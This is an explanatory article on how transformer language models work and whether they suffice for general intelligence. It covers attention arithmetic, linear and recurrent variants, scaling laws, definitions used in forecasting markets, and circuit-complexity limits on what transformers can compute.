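# Are Transformers Enough for Advanced AI? Sufficiency, Loss Landscapes and Local Minima in Architecture Search

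## How a transformer works and how it is trained

A transformer is a neural network for sequences such as text. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a transformer, attention layers, which mix information between positions in the sequence, alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors, its model beat every earlier system on a standard English-to-German test by more than two points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Almost all leading AI systems, including ChatGPT, now descend from that model. Researchers disagree about whether the design is enough to reach general intelligence, meaning an AI as capable as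 people across the whole range of intellectual work.

### Tokens, vectors and layers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The 2017 translation system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. Each token has its own vector, a list of numbers (512 in the basic 2017 model), and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the weights.

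The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per position. The vector for "bank" starts out the same in every text, but after a few layers it can carry the information that this particular bank lends money. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is the model's prediction of the next token.

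Attention by itself ignores word order, so the model needs separate information about position. The 2017 design added a pattern of sines and cosines to each input vector. Many recent models rotate some of the vectors inside each attention layer by an angle that depends on position, as Hanada explains in the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

### Attention step by step

From the vector at each position, an attention layer computes three new ones by multiplying it with three matrices of weights. The query encodes what sort of information would be useful at this position. The key encodes what sort of information this position holds, and the value is the information itself, in the form in which other positions will receive it. The layer then compares queries with keys and uses the results to mix the values:

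Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here Q, K and V are tables with one query, key or value per row, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 by raising e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the total of the results.

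Suppose a transformer is computing the new vector for "her" from the three tokens "Anna", "lost" and "her", and the query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1). Then d is 4 and √d is 2.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| lost | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| her | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 2) |

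The output is 0.665 × (10, 0) + 0.090 × (0, 10) + 0.245 × (2, 2) = (7.14, 1.39). About two thirds of the weight falls on "Anna", the word that "her" refers to. In a real model, the vectors are far longer and their entries are learned during training.

The division by √d keeps the softmax from becoming too sharp. Without it, the weight on "Anna" in the example would be 0.87 and the weight on "lost" under 0.02. Longer vectors make the problem worse, because the typical size of the dot product of two random vectors grows with the square root of their length. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very sharp weights make the slope that training follows almost zero.

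Language models add a mask that hides later tokens. When the layer computes the vector for "lost", it sets the score for "her" to minus infinity, which gives "her" a weight of zero. The model could hardly learn to predict the next token if it already had access to that token. With this mask, full attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token.

A single set of queries, keys and values can capture only a limited range of relations between words, so each attention layer runs several sets in parallel, called heads. Hanada gives the example of the name "Franklin", which should pass on facts about Rosalind Franklin next to "DNA" and about Benjamin Franklin next to "$100". The 2017 model had eight heads per layer, and a version with a single head scored 0.9 BLEU points lower.

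### The cost of length and the KV cache

In the example, "Anna" needs one comparison, "lost" two and "her" three, for a total of six. For n tokens, each head in each layer makes n(n+1)/2 comparisons. That is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and 2,001,000 for 2,000 tokens, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. At 128,000 tokens, a length that several commercial systems accept, the count is about 8.2 billion. Singh (2026) notes in *Not All Attention Is Equal* that this quadratic growth can dominate the expense of running a model at such lengths. It hardly matters for short texts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) worked mostly with 1,024 tokens at a time and left the quadratic term out of their estimates of training compute.

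A transformer generates text one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running again. Because of the mask, a new token cannot affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software stores them in the KV cache. The 10,001st token then takes 10,001 comparisons in each head, rather than the 50 million needed to recompute everything. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes two remaining problems: reading the prompt takes quadratically many comparisons, and the memory used by the cache then grows in proportion to the length of the text. Both have led researchers to look for more efficient variants such as linear attention, which compresses the past into a memory of fixed size.

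Some designs shrink the cache while keeping full attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 32 query heads in each layer that share 4 sets of keys and values, according to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026). This makes the cache an eighth of the size it would be with one set per head.

### Feed-forward layers, residual connections and experts

An attention layer outputs a weighted sum of values, and a stack of weighted sums would gain little from its depth, as Hanada points out. The feed-forward layer addresses this. It takes the vector at one position, expands it (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the 2017 model), replaces every negative number with zero, and shrinks the result back to 512. Replacing negative numbers with zero puts a bend in an otherwise straight-line function, and with enough such bends a network can approximate very complicated functions. In a transformer with standard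 proportions, the feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the weights in the stack.

Both kinds of layer sit inside a residual connection, which adds the layer's output to its input, x + f(x), so each layer adjusts the vector instead of replacing it. Hanada explains that without this shortcut, many rounds of attention could erase the information about the position's original token. Layer normalization rescales the numbers to keep them in a range where training runs smoothly.

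The feed-forward layers hold most of the weights, so they are the obvious place to reduce computation. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and a gate that sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and the gate picks 8 per token, so each token uses only 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion weights. The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main way commercial systems increase a model's size without a proportional increase in the computation needed to run it. The drawback is that graphics processors work best on large, regular multiplications, while sending tokens to different experts makes the multiplications irregular and leaves some experts overloaded and others idle.

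### Pretraining

A transformer is first trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the loss of several of the company's models on OpenAI's own code. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability on the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent. The loss cannot reach zero, because people who write text or code choose among several reasonable continuations. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language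 Models* (2023) splits the expected loss into the entropy of the language, which no model can remove, and an excess that a better model can reduce. Nobody can separate the two from the text alone, and OpenAI does not know the entropy of its own data.

Gradient descent does the reducing. It computes, for every weight θ, the slope of the loss L with respect to that weight, and moves the weight a small step downhill:

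θ → θ − ε · ∂L/∂θ

The factor ε is the learning rate. Suppose the model has one weight, θ, the loss is θ², and θ is now 4. The slope is 8. With ε = 0.1, the weight moves to 3.2 and the loss falls from 16 to 10.24. With ε = 1.1, the weight overshoots to −4.8 and the loss rises to 23.04, which is why the steps have to be small. Each step uses the slope on a random sample of the training text because using all of it would take too long. Training the larger 2017 model took 300,000 steps. The procedure stops wherever the slope is zero, which may be at a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss although a lower loss exists elsewhere.

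Backpropagation finds all the slopes together. Because the network is a long chain of simple operations, the chain rule of calculus lets backpropagation work backwards from the loss, computing the slopes for each layer from those of the layer above it. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that this backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and that the two together take about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of training text. For the largest model in their study, with 1.5 billion weights, that makes 9 billion operations per token.

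### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text, which is not always useful. Hanada notes that when given a question, it may continue with a list of similar questions. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses and then by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the model generates several responses to a prompt, each response receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded responses more probable. The slope is the same as in pretraining, but multiplied by the reward. If two attempts at a sum earn 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, only the right one changes the weights. Rewards can come from an automatic check of the answer or from a second model trained to match human preferences.

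Much of the recent gain in ability came from this stage. Developers used it to train models to write a chain of thought, intermediate tokens that they produce before the answer and can read back. OpenAI reports that such reasoning raises ability drastically without lowering the pretraining loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that the company's loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concluded that its progress in that period came almost entirely from training after pretraining. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during that time. The loss has been falling again since GPT-5.3.

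### Scaling laws

The loss falls with scale in a regular way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text, writes the basic scaling law as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute spent on training, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to data. The excess loss, L − L∞, is thus proportional to compute to the power −α. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the simplest case, with the floor at zero, and found an α of about 0.05 over eight orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, about a million.

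Small reductions in loss add up over a text. By Hanada's formula, reducing the loss by 0.01 per token makes a given 1,000-token passage e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable.

The same arithmetic can convert an architecture's improvement in loss into an equivalent increase in compute. With α at 0.05, a design whose loss is 3 percent lower at equal compute does as well as the original design would with about 1.8 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues reported that the shape of a transformer matters little, since a network with 6 layers and very long vectors came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 layers and shorter vectors. By their own exponent, however, a 3 percent difference in loss is equivalent to nearly doubling the compute.

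### Why the design took over

A recurrent network, the earlier standard for text, computes its state at each word from its state at the previous word, so the steps within one text have to run in order, however many processors are available. A transformer processes all the positions of a training text at once, so researchers could use far more compute to train it in the same time.

The design has remained in use since then, and people disagree about what that means. Some expect transformers to reach general intelligence with more compute and better training. Others suspect that research is stuck in a local minimum among designs, where every small change to the transformer makes it worse and a better, very different network goes unexplored.

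## What counts as a transformer, and what "sufficient" means

People who disagree about whether transformers are sufficient for general intelligence are often arguing about different claims. "Transformer" can mean the 2017 network, with softmax attention in every layer, or almost any deep network that handles tokens. "Sufficient" can mean that some setting of the weights would produce general intelligence, or that a company could afford to find that setting. "Transformer" is hard to define because attention without its softmax can be rewritten algebraically as a recurrent network, the kind of design that transformers replaced.

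### Attention without the softmax

If a layer skips the softmax, its output at a position with query q is a plain sum over the tokens so far:

output = (q·k₁)v₁ + (q·k₂)v₂ + … + (q·kₜ)vₜ

Matrix multiplication gives the same result however one groups it, so (qᵀk)vᵀ equals qᵀ(kvᵀ). Here kvᵀ is a table: the number in row a and column b is entry a of the key times entry b of the value. Every term now begins with the same qᵀ, so a program can add up the tables first and bring in the query at the end. If S stands for the running total, each new token requires only

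S ← S + kvᵀ, and then output = qᵀS

Linear attention is a recurrent network with a fixed-size memory, a rule for updating it and a way of reading it. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) gives the derivation. The design is called linear because the computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

The sentence fragment "Anna lost her" from the earlier example works as a test. With the same keys and values as before, S has four rows of two numbers:

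| After reading | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (20, 0) | (10, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| lost | (20, 0) | (10, 20) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| her | (20, 0) | (12, 22) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |

The query for "her" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so we add row 1 twice and rows 3 and 4 once each, leaving out row 2, which gives (44, 4). Computing the three dot products first (4, 0 and 2) and then weighting the values gives the same result: 4 × (10, 0) + 2 × (2, 2) = (44, 4). These weights do not sum to 1, so Katharopoulos and colleagues keep a second running total, of the keys alone. The dot product of that total with the query is 6, and dividing (44, 4) by 6 gives (7.33, 0.67), compared with (7.14, 1.39) from the softmax.

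Exact softmax attention does not fit into such a table. Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that it would take queries and keys of infinite length, so a softmax layer has to keep its whole KV cache. Dropping the cache saves a lot of memory. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, most layers in Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, keep one table of 128 by 128 numbers per head. A plain cache of keys and values, each 128 numbers long, would outgrow that table after 64 tokens, and K3 accepts a million.

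What the layer gives up is clean recall. Reading the finished table with the key for "lost", (0, 2, 0, 0), ought to bring back a multiple of its value, (0, 10). It brings back (24, 44), because the keys for "Anna" and "her" overlap with it and their values leak in. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, identified this limit on capacity. They also showed that the mechanism is formally equivalent to a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes the weights of another. Their remedy, the delta rule, erases some of what the table holds under a key before writing there:

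S ← S − βk(kᵀS) + βkvᵀ

If the key has length 1 and β is 1, reading with the same key immediately after the write returns exactly v. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the layer with the 128 by 128 table, adds a gate that first multiplies each row of S by its own learned factor. Its update in matrix form is S ← (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) S + βkvᵀ, where I is the matrix that leaves S unchanged and Diag(α) holds the factors. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) analyses KDA as a linear recurrent network. *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025), written by KDA's makers, describes it as a linear attention module that makes better use of "limited finite-state RNN memory", where RNN stands for recurrent neural network.

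State-space models lead to the same place from control theory. They are recurrent networks whose fixed-size state follows a learned linear rule, and Mamba is the best-known family. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, simplified Mamba's rule for their second version, Mamba-2, to what amounts to

S ← aS + kvᵀ

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current token. With a fixed at 1 this is linear attention. With a at 0.5, the table has halved the contribution of "Anna" twice by the time it reaches "her", and the output falls from (44, 4) to (14, 4). Dao and Gu add in a footnote that the link in their title holds only for certain kinds of attention. Softmax attention is not one of them.

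### Three definitions and the hard cases

Under a strict definition, a transformer is a network with softmax attention in every layer that mixes tokens. Researchers who compare architectures mostly use the word this way. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) distinguishes the two in its title, and *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports by how many points its state-space model beats "Transformers".

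Under a majority definition, a model is a transformer if some form of attention does most of the mixing. The best worked-out version comes from the rules of a betting market on Manifold, *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Softmax attention, linear attention and "other direct variants" count as attention, but recurrence, convolution and state-space layers don't. A hybrid qualifies if attention accounts for more than half of the mixing, measured by the number of weights in the relevant layers. If that can't be determined, the market goes by the developer's own description. In February 2026, Manifold's traders, who bet play money, put the chance that the first AGI will be a transformer at 51 percent.

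Under a loose definition, any stack of token mixers and feed-forward layers is a transformer. A recurrent network with feed-forward layers between its recurrent layers would qualify, so "transformers are sufficient" would mean nearly the same thing as "deep learning is sufficient".

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the model that most needs a ruling on whether it counts as a transformer. Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026, and it is the strongest model that anyone can download. It has 93 layers, of which 69 are KDA layers, as in K3, released in July, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. The other 24 layers used full attention over the entire text in K3. K3.1 Pro replaces this with a type of sparse attention that DeepSeek introduced in September 2025, so none of its layers attends to the whole text. In each sparse layer, a small learned component called the indexer selects at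 most 2,048 earlier positions for each query, and the layer attends only to those. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2 percent. Tokens that the indexer doesn't select stay in storage, and it may select them at the next step.

Moonshot's K3 uses global attention in 24 of its 93 layers, which is close to the median for hybrids. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compared seven of them and found that the median model uses global attention in a quarter of its layers. Raschka notes that K3 also differs from the 2017 design in having no position codes and in having residual connections that let a layer draw on earlier layers through an attention score. Leaving out position codes makes some sense given the recurrent layers. Dao and Gu observe that the decay factor *a* already carries information about distance, since older tokens have faded more.

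Here is how the definitions sort the cases:

| Model | Strict | Majority | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 (sparse attention) | Yes, unless every earlier token has to take part | Yes | Yes |
| Mamba | No | No by Manifold's list, though Mamba-2 is linear attention with a decay | Yes, roughly |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (hybrid) | No: 69 of 93 layers have no softmax | Yes if KDA is attention, no if it is recurrence | Yes |
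| Diffusion language model with softmax layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these, MiniMax M3 departs least from the standard transformer. According to the developers of the model-serving software vLLM (2026), it scores the stored text in blocks of 128 tokens, selects the best blocks for each query, and runs ordinary softmax attention over the tokens in those blocks. Anyone who defines a transformer by the ability of any token to attend to any other also needs to know how good the selection is, which can't be determined from the layer type alone. The "roughly" applies to Mamba because its original version folds the feed-forward step into the mixing layer.

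Most people seem to have the majority definition in mind, but its result can depend on what developers call a layer. Manifold's list includes linear attention and excludes Mamba. Before adding the new token, plain linear attention leaves S unchanged, Mamba-2 multiplies it by one number, and KDA multiplies each row by a different number and then mixes the rows. Mamba-2 is therefore mathematically closer to plain linear attention than KDA is, yet KDA counts as attention because its developers named it that. If KDA counted as recurrence, only 26 percent of K3.1 Pro's layers would be attention layers. A hybrid such as Jamba, which mixes a minority of softmax layers with Mamba layers, fails the majority test even though its softmax layers attend to everything.

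A diffusion language model differs from an ordinary one in its training goal and order of generation. It starts from a text whose tokens are blank or scrambled and fills in many positions at once over several passes, while an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The layers can stay the same except for the mask that hides later tokens, and the 2017 transformer already read its source sentence without that mask. Opinions still differ on whether such a model counts as a transformer. Under the rules of Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?*, diffusion is meaningfully different from a transformer, but mixture-of-experts is not.

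The most practical convention is to call a network a transformer if it alternates some kind of attention with feed-forward layers, and to name the kind of attention where it matters. Under this convention, K3.1 Pro is a hybrid transformer, and Mamba is closely related but not a transformer. The distinction is partly a matter of vocabulary, so little should depend on it.

### The Frankle–Rush wager

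Two researchers have bet on that line. Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold "the state-of-the-art position" on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush, then at Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, bet that it would not. The quoted words come from Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a market that mirrors the bet. As of early December 2026, the bet is still open.

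Rush explained his side of the bet to Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. He thought nothing important in the core of transformers had changed in five years, and that code from 2017 would still be much the same. He bet against another five such years because of S4, an early state-space model from the line of research that led to Mamba. He saw it as closer to structured prediction, a family of methods that includes hidden Markov models and context-free grammars, though he granted that it could also be compared to a recurrent network. He still expected to lose because, he said, training a very large model means planning years ahead, and people who do that avoid major changes even when something better may exist.

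Forecasters mostly agreed that Rush would lose, but with very different degrees of confidence. On Manifold, the chance of a transformer-like winner was 56 percent in August 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. On Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), a question with almost the same wording, was at 98 percent in November 2025, with 19 forecasters. Both crowds are small. Part of the gap may come from the vague phrase "Transformer-like", since Manifold's traders asked whether mixture-of-experts models and hybrids such as Jamba would count. One trader asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models and reported his answer that if the experts are transformers, so is the model. Another sold a "no" position, believing that research would turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning.

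Who wins the bet depends heavily on the definition. Under the loose definition, Frankle almost always wins, even if Mamba leads every benchmark, which cannot be what either man meant. Under the majority definition, he wins if the leader is a softmax transformer or a model like K3.1 Pro, and loses if most of the leader's mixing layers are state-space layers. Under the strict definition, Rush wins if the leader is a model like K3.1 Pro.

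That last case is plausible. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported five benchmarks on which the model beat Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, including Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 70 percent to Opus 5.5's 67.7. It trailed Opus 5.5 narrowly on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Rush could fairly argue that 69 of its 93 layers are linear recurrences, relatives of the S4 model that made him take the bet. Frankle could answer that "Transformer-like" was plainly meant to be generous, and that Moonshot presents the layers as attention. The bet's wording favours Frankle. A strict judge also could not inspect the likely winners, because the companies behind the strongest closed models do not disclose which layers they use.

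### What "sufficient" can mean

In the weakest sense, "sufficient" refers to expressive power, meaning that some setting of the weights would make the network compute what general intelligence requires. A proof of this doesn't show how to find those weights, because the mathematician chooses them by hand. For example, Siems and colleagues prove that a single layer of their modified KDA can track any sequence of shuffles of four objects. But they also cite work showing that recurrent layers of this type have no way to correct errors, so small disturbances build up over a long sequence and corrupt the record. A model in use may therefore lose track of the objects even though the right weights exist.

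Learnability is a stronger requirement, because gradient descent has to find good weights from data that people can collect. A network with enough expressive power could still fail, for instance because training settles at a poor local minimum in the loss landscape, or because its training text never exercises the ability in question.

Sufficiency also requires a feasible amount of compute. By the simplest scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, so an ability that appears only after several such halvings is out of reach in practice. The compute needed to run the model matters as well. Over a million tokens, full attention makes about 500 billion comparisons per head in each layer. Limiting each query to 2,048 positions reduces this to about 2 billion, plus the compute the indexer uses to choose them. K3.1 Pro has sparse and recurrent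 layers for this reason. Anyone who insists on the strict definition therefore has to defend sufficiency for the version that needs the most compute.

The claim also changes with what surrounds the network. A pretrained transformer that only continues text is one candidate. After reinforcement learning, it can also write a chain of thought and check its own work. With tools, it can run a program instead of multiplying in its weights, or write notes to a file and read them next week. A critic may say that needing notes to remember last week shows what transformers lack, and a defender will reply that people keep notes too. They disagree about which part of the system does the thinking. Manifold's AGI market has a sensible rule for this, which is to judge a system by the model that does most of the reasoning and planning and ignore the machinery that fetches documents for it.

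The claim most worth examining is that a transformer can reach general intelligence at a cost someone will pay. "Transformer" here means the whole family, including hybrids, and the system may use reinforcement learning, tools and written memory as long as no different kind of network does the reasoning. The purist version, which allows only pretraining and requires full attention in every layer, is much easier to attack, and the leading developers have already moved beyond pretraining alone.

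"General intelligence" also needs a definition. Here it means matching skilled workers in every field of intellectual work. This standard concerns only what the system can do, so it doesn't require consciousness, physical labour or humanlike thinking. Breadth is the hard part. A system that could prove theorems no mathematician could prove would still fall short if it couldn't settle into an unfamiliar job over a few months, as a new employee does. A lower bar, such as matching the average adult on written tests, would make the sufficiency claim much easier to defend but much less interesting.

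### Sufficient, necessary and best

One can believe that transformers are sufficient without believing that they are necessary. The human brain shows that general intelligence does not require softmax attention over stored tokens, but it does not show whether softmax attention would also work.

Confusion about "best" does the most damage, because the complaint that research is stuck in a local minimum is about whether the transformer is the best architecture. The minimum in question is in the architecture landscape, meaning the loss a design reaches after training, as a function of the design. Suppose a very different network could reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, but no series of small improvements led to it from the transformer. The transformer would then be at a local minimum, but it could still be sufficient if someone paid for ten times the compute. If the factor were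 a million, it would be insufficient in practice. So whether a local minimum matters for sufficiency depends on the size of the gap between the transformer and the better design. Rush told Potts that it would be a real coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on today's hardware were also the smartest one, which is a reason to expect some gap.

The wager and Manifold's AGI market both depend on which design is ahead at a given moment, so the transformer could lose either one and still be sufficient. If a state-space model led every benchmark on New Year's Day, a transformer might still reach general intelligence a year later or at greater expense. A transformer that did the whole range of intellectual work would prove sufficiency, but only for the kind of attention and the tools it used.

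## What a transformer can and cannot compute

A transformer's expressive power is the set of problems it could solve with some setting of its weights. This is the part of the sufficiency question where mathematicians have proofs. Some problems appear to be beyond any transformer that answers in one pass, without writing intermediate tokens first.

### One pass as a shallow circuit

Theorists compare transformers with circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and outputs 1 if at least k of them are 1. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length n (like n² or n³, but not 2ⁿ) and the depth does not grow with n. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

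These circuits are good at counting. Two layers of gates can determine whether an odd number of five bits are 1. The first layer has five gates, which test for at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ones. The second layer is a single gate that receives the outputs of the gates for 1, 3 and 5 and the reversed outputs of the gates for 2 and 4, and tests for at least 3 ones. If the input has three ones, the last gate receives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, and outputs 1. If the input has two ones, the last gate receives only two ones and outputs 0. The same method works for a million bits, with many more gates but still two layers.

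*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a one-pass transformer can solve only problems in TC0. Its main assumption is that, for a text of n tokens, every number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to log n, which is enough to write down a position in the text. A number of 2·log₂(n) bits can take only n² values, so a circuit can replace any calculation on it, such as the exponential in the softmax, with a lookup table of n² rows. For 1,024 tokens, that is about a million rows. The rest of an attention layer is a sum of n weighted values, which threshold gates can compute in constant depth by counting the ones in each binary column. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a fixed number of layers of gates. Because the transformer also has a fixed number of layers, a longer text makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

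*Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) shows that the TC⁰ bound holds even at levels of precision far beyond anything practical. The bound is also fairly tight, since Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that can evaluate any TC⁰ circuit written out in its prompt. Softmax averaging gives the transformer this much power. If each head could attend only to the single best-matching token, the transformer couldn't even tell whether most of n bits are 1.

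### Tracking five objects

The standard example of a problem that seems to lie outside TC0 is following objects as they change places. Put objects A to E in positions 1 to 5, and swap positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 5, then 3 and 4:

ABCDE → BACDE → BCADE → ECADB → ECDAB

Applying the same four swaps in reverse order gives DEBCA, so the result depends on the order of the swaps as well as the number of each kind. With two objects, all that matters is whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which the small circuit above computes. With three or four objects, the order of the swaps already matters, but mathematicians can break the reorderings into a few stages of counting in twos and threes, which they can't do with five.

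David Barrington proved in the 1980s that five objects are also enough to encode logic. His method uses two particular reorderings, a and b, each of which moves all five objects. To compute "x and y", it applies a if x is true, applies b if y is true, then undoes a if x is true and undoes b if y is true. If either is false, the objects end where they began. If both are true, the result is another reordering that moves all five objects, so it can serve as the input to the next "and". With four objects, the resulting reorderings move nothing after a few rounds of nesting.

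Tracking five objects through a string of reorderings is complete for NC1, a class that *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) defines by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in NC1 can be turned into such a string. If a one-pass transformer could track five objects over any number of steps, TC0 would therefore equal NC1. Most theorists think the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

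A logarithm grows slowly, however. A network can combine neighbouring pairs of swaps into single reorderings, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one by one. There are 120 possible reorderings, so one table of 14,400 entries covers every pair. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. If each layer of a transformer did one round, 20 layers would handle a text of a million swaps, and large models have many more layers. The theorem rules out a single network that works at every length, but not networks that work at every length anyone uses. Merrill and Sabharwal give the same caveat about their own result.

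They also list harder problems that a one-pass transformer can't solve exactly at all lengths unless TC0 is much larger than theorists believe. These include solving systems of linear equations, checking whether a grammar generates a sentence, and planning. The result closest to an unconditional limit concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant without the minus signs. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1×4 + 2×3 = 10. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that threshold circuits of polynomial size and constant depth can't compute the permanent if a very simple program can generate the circuits for every length.

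### Whether the separation is still open

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow writes that Anthropic's proof shows that circuits of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute the permanent. He adds that this doesn't imply the matching statement about circuits that work on bits, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes, which include TC0 and NC1.

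In June 2026, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still listed a superpolynomial lower bound for TC0 as a central open problem. No strong bounds are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. Showing that TC0 ≠ NC1 requires a superpolynomial bound for TC0, and none of the autumn's results proves one, so the separation still appears to be open. Even a proof of P ≠ NP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks could come at any time, would not settle the question.

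Other news from the autumn weakens confidence in unproved hardness assumptions generally. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) recounts how three long-standing conjectures fell within a few weeks in October. Two of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH), concerned how long it takes to determine whether a logical formula can be true, and theorists had built hundreds of results on them. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent, then raised it to 96 after the VP ≠ VNP result. Impossibility results for transformers that rest on beliefs about complexity classes deserve at least a similar reduction in confidence.

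### What chain of thought adds

Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem doesn't apply once a transformer can read its own output. Each pass is still a shallow circuit, but a chain of thought runs many passes in sequence, and the chain can get longer as the problem grows.

Tracking the five objects then becomes easy. The model writes ECADB, reads it back together with the next swap, "3 and 4", and writes ECDAB. Each step needs only the latest arrangement and one swap, however long the list is, and the number of steps equals the number of swaps.

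The general proof uses the same idea to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. At each step, the transformer outputs the machine's internal state, the symbol the machine just wrote and the direction it moved. To compute the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the machine. It finds the machine's position by counting moves, which attention does well. For example, two moves right and one left put the machine one square to the right of the start. The transformer then attends to the most recent token that records a write to that square, or to the original input if there is none. A small table in the feed-forward layers gives the next step.

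The two researchers showed in a 2023 follow-up that the gain depends on how many tokens the model writes. Writing a logarithmic number of tokens adds little. Writing a number proportional to the input's length is enough for any task that requires only a fixed amount of memory, including tracking five objects. With polynomially many tokens, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. It can't go beyond P because it makes polynomially many passes and each takes polynomial time, so the total time is also polynomial.

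Earlier papers had called transformers Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal point out that those proofs relied on the stronger assumptions of infinite precision and feed-forward layers of unlimited power. With infinite precision, one number can hold a Turing machine's entire tape in its digits. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so it can hold a tape of only 32 squares marked 0 or 1.

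The proof for chain of thought uses realistic numbers, but it requires the model to be able to attend to the whole chain. A model that accepts a million tokens can't keep every step of a billion-step computation in its context. Strictly speaking, every real transformer is a finite machine, just as every laptop is. Both become general-purpose in practice when they can store and retrieve data elsewhere.

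### The same limit in recurrent networks

Many modern recurrent networks update their memory at every token but still have the same one-pass limit as transformers when following swaps, because their developers made the updates simple enough to compute in parallel.

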